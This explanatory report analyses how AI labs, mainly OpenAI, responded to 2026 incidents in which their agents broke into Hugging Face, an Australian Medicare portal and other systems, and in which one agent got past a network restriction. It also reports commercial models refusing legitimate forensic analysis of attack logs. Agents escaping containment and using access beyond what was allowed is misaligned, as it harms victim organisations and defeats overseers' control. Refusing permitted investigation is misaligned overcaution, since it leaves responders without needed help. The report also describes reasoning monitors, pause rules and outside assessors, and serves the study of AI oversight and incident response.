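Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had by then closed the weaknesses the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. An AI system that sorts security alerts had helped staff detect the intrusion.

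Staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

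Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before an incident. The same filters could block requests from a hospital or a power company during an attack, so a continuity manager should test her chosen model with a sample of real attack records to see whether it answers.

Hugging Face also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, so its weekend cover was probably too slow.

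### The Medicare portal

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. OpenAI found it in a review after the Hugging Face attack, while searching billions of past training and test runs. It had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages released in November.

At 2:42 a.m. Australian time on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Large AI labs ought to have a direct contact for a national government, but OpenAI had not mentioned any 24-hour government contacts when the Future of Life Institute asked about them.

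Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

OpenAI knew for at least 29 days about a weakness that other intruders could have used, while the agency had no chance to close it. Checking the facts first is sensible if it avoids alarming a government over nothing, but OpenAI could have sent a short message with the portal's name, the date and a phone number, and provided the details later. The delay was also nearly twice California's 15-day limit for reporting critical incidents, though that limit may not cover this breach.

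OpenAI had acted faster in July, when it contacted Hugging Face on the day its staff found the stolen credentials. Those staff were already responding to an emergency, whereas the people who found the problem in August were reviewing old records, and perhaps nothing in the plan required them to treat a two-month-old breach as urgent. If so, OpenAI could fix this by setting a deadline for notifying the victim that runs from the moment any employee finds a breach, however old it is.

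Services Australia's response tested a different plan. Its security staff first looked into the message on a Friday afternoon, began checking the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. They took the portal offline at six that evening as a precaution.

Escalation was slower. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact because it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The minister's advisers heard about it in a routine meeting on 17 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on the 19th, nine days after the email. An aide to the minister had asked that afternoon whether the agency had involved the institute, and said people would want to know when the institute had been told.

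The rating was reasonable for the damage done, but it did not reflect that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system by itself. A severity scale based only on lost data will rate an unprecedented event too low. Adding a question such as "has this ever happened before?" would take very little effort and bring senior people in sooner.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured security tests. The first breach happened in April, so the public learned of it three to four months later. Without knowing when Anthropic discovered the breach, readers cannot tell whether the delay reflects slow detection, slow disclosure or both.

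Anthropic then stopped security tests run by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. Pausing a whole class of tests is a good response when staff don't know how many of them have the same fault, because checking them one by one would leave the unchecked ones running.

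Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for similar breaches of Australian government systems and found none. Information Age reports that he said the company would tell the authorities about any such activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". This is a much better standard than 29 days, but so far Anthropic has only promised to meet it.

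Meta and Google later disclosed incidents too. When California sued OpenAI in November, a company spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Although this is a fair answer to the charge that only OpenAI lost control of its agents, it does little to answer the charge that staff missed warnings for weeks, because that depends on what each lab did after the first alert.

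Some of the year's incidents involved Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models for several labs. Dubach notes that OpenAI said these were separate from the Hugging Face attack. A shared contractor can give labs early warning, since a fault it finds in one lab's tests may also affect the others. The dates on which Irregular told each lab would show whether it did so in 2026. A lab's contract could require such a contractor to phone within a day of finding a fault, and the lab could test the number like any other on its contact list.

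### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI now requires a pause in any activity that responders can't clear within 30 minutes, a rule aimed directly at the decision of 27 June. It is also developing a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. That system would not have stopped a test that on-call staff decided to continue after answering the alert.

The new rule could still fail in the same way the response did in June. Responders had established that the activity was real but judged it harmless because it came from a hacking test. Under the new rule, a similar team might call the alarm false for the same reason. OpenAI could prevent this by counting an alarm as false only if the reported activity did not happen.

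Pausing by default makes sense even if most alarms are false. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in wasted computing, and one alarm in 200 is the start of a breach that would do $50 million of harm. Ignoring an alarm then costs $250,000 on average, so pausing every time is cheaper. Staff who have paused for 199 false alarms will be strongly tempted to dismiss the next one, which is a good reason to make the pause automatic.

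OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the monitors read the models' written reasoning and the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But it is weak evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from reviewing its records of this attack to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behaviour, so they should be expected to catch it.

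An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack. OpenAI gains more from the new monitoring if the pause rule works, and testing either one alone would provide little evidence of how well they work together.

OpenAI is also adding a procedure to its safety incident plan for models that act against their instructions. The procedure will set out which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must take part. It will also clarify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify the victims and approve a restart. This suggests that the old plan was vague on at least some of these points. The authority to approve a restart is the most relevant to July, when OpenAI repaired the damaged service and resumed testing without dealing with the agents' behaviour.

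Kwon said the company now notifies affected organisations immediately and keeps them updated. It had informed more than 100 organisations by October. It was also spending over $500,000 a day on searching records back to November 2025 for other incidents. Without this search, the Medicare breach would probably have remained unknown. But the search finds breaches long after the harm is done, and a good alarm would have been far cheaper.

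### The incident of 20 September

The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools.

This reaction was much stronger than the one in June, when staff let a suspicious test continue, and it is the best public evidence that OpenAI changed how it responds. However, the containment had failed again two months after the first repairs began. Outsiders also can't tell from this incident whether the 30-minute rule works, because they would need to know when the agent made contact, when the alarm went off and when the run stopped.

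Public attention may also have contributed to the pause. The company had apologised for one attack and was about to face questions over another, so managers had good reason to be cautious. Because such caution tends to fade, an exercise in 2028 would be a harder test of the repairs than an incident in September 2026.

### What outside reviewers could see

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents,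 which were often unreliable.

Their report provides good evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's response, because the company's investigation and planned repairs were outside the agreed scope. The three researchers also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read were from 7 July or later. Both start dates exclude the warnings in May.

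Critics of the response mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both drew on the technical report for their lists of missed signs. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts that made it look bad. But it also chose which facts to publish, so outsiders can't tell whether 27 June was the only time staff let such a test continue.

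METR later called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Interviews are especially important for judging a response, because records of the agents' actions can show when an alarm should have gone off but not why the people on duty let the test run.

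On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first of the embedded assessors it had promised in September. METR's work will include examining the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI would detect a model that secretly worked against the company. Both assessments could test OpenAI's ability to detect problems, but neither clearly covers what staff do after detecting one.

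The assessors' access may also be too narrow for that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. An investigator would probably learn from those messages who heard about the agents' behaviour in May. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

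Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo meets. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article describes come from the assessors' own announcements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, calls the four assessors a good choice but says the arrangement gives less access than Sam Altman promised. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

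By December 2026, none of this had provided an independent test of the repairs. Apollo's team will work at OpenAI for four months, so its reports are unlikely before the spring of 2027. Until then, the evidence consists of OpenAI's own tests, its claim about the monitors and the incident in September.

A court might eventually obtain more from OpenAI. California's suit, filed on the day OpenAI announced its assessors, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. It cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. The state wants $2,500 for each violation from each defendant. If a judge counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants,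 the penalty would be $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day to search its records. A judge could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than a fine of that size.

OpenAI could check its most important repair without a court or an assessor. It could remove the date from the 27 June alert, send it early one Sunday to on-call staff who have never seen it, and record how many pause the test.
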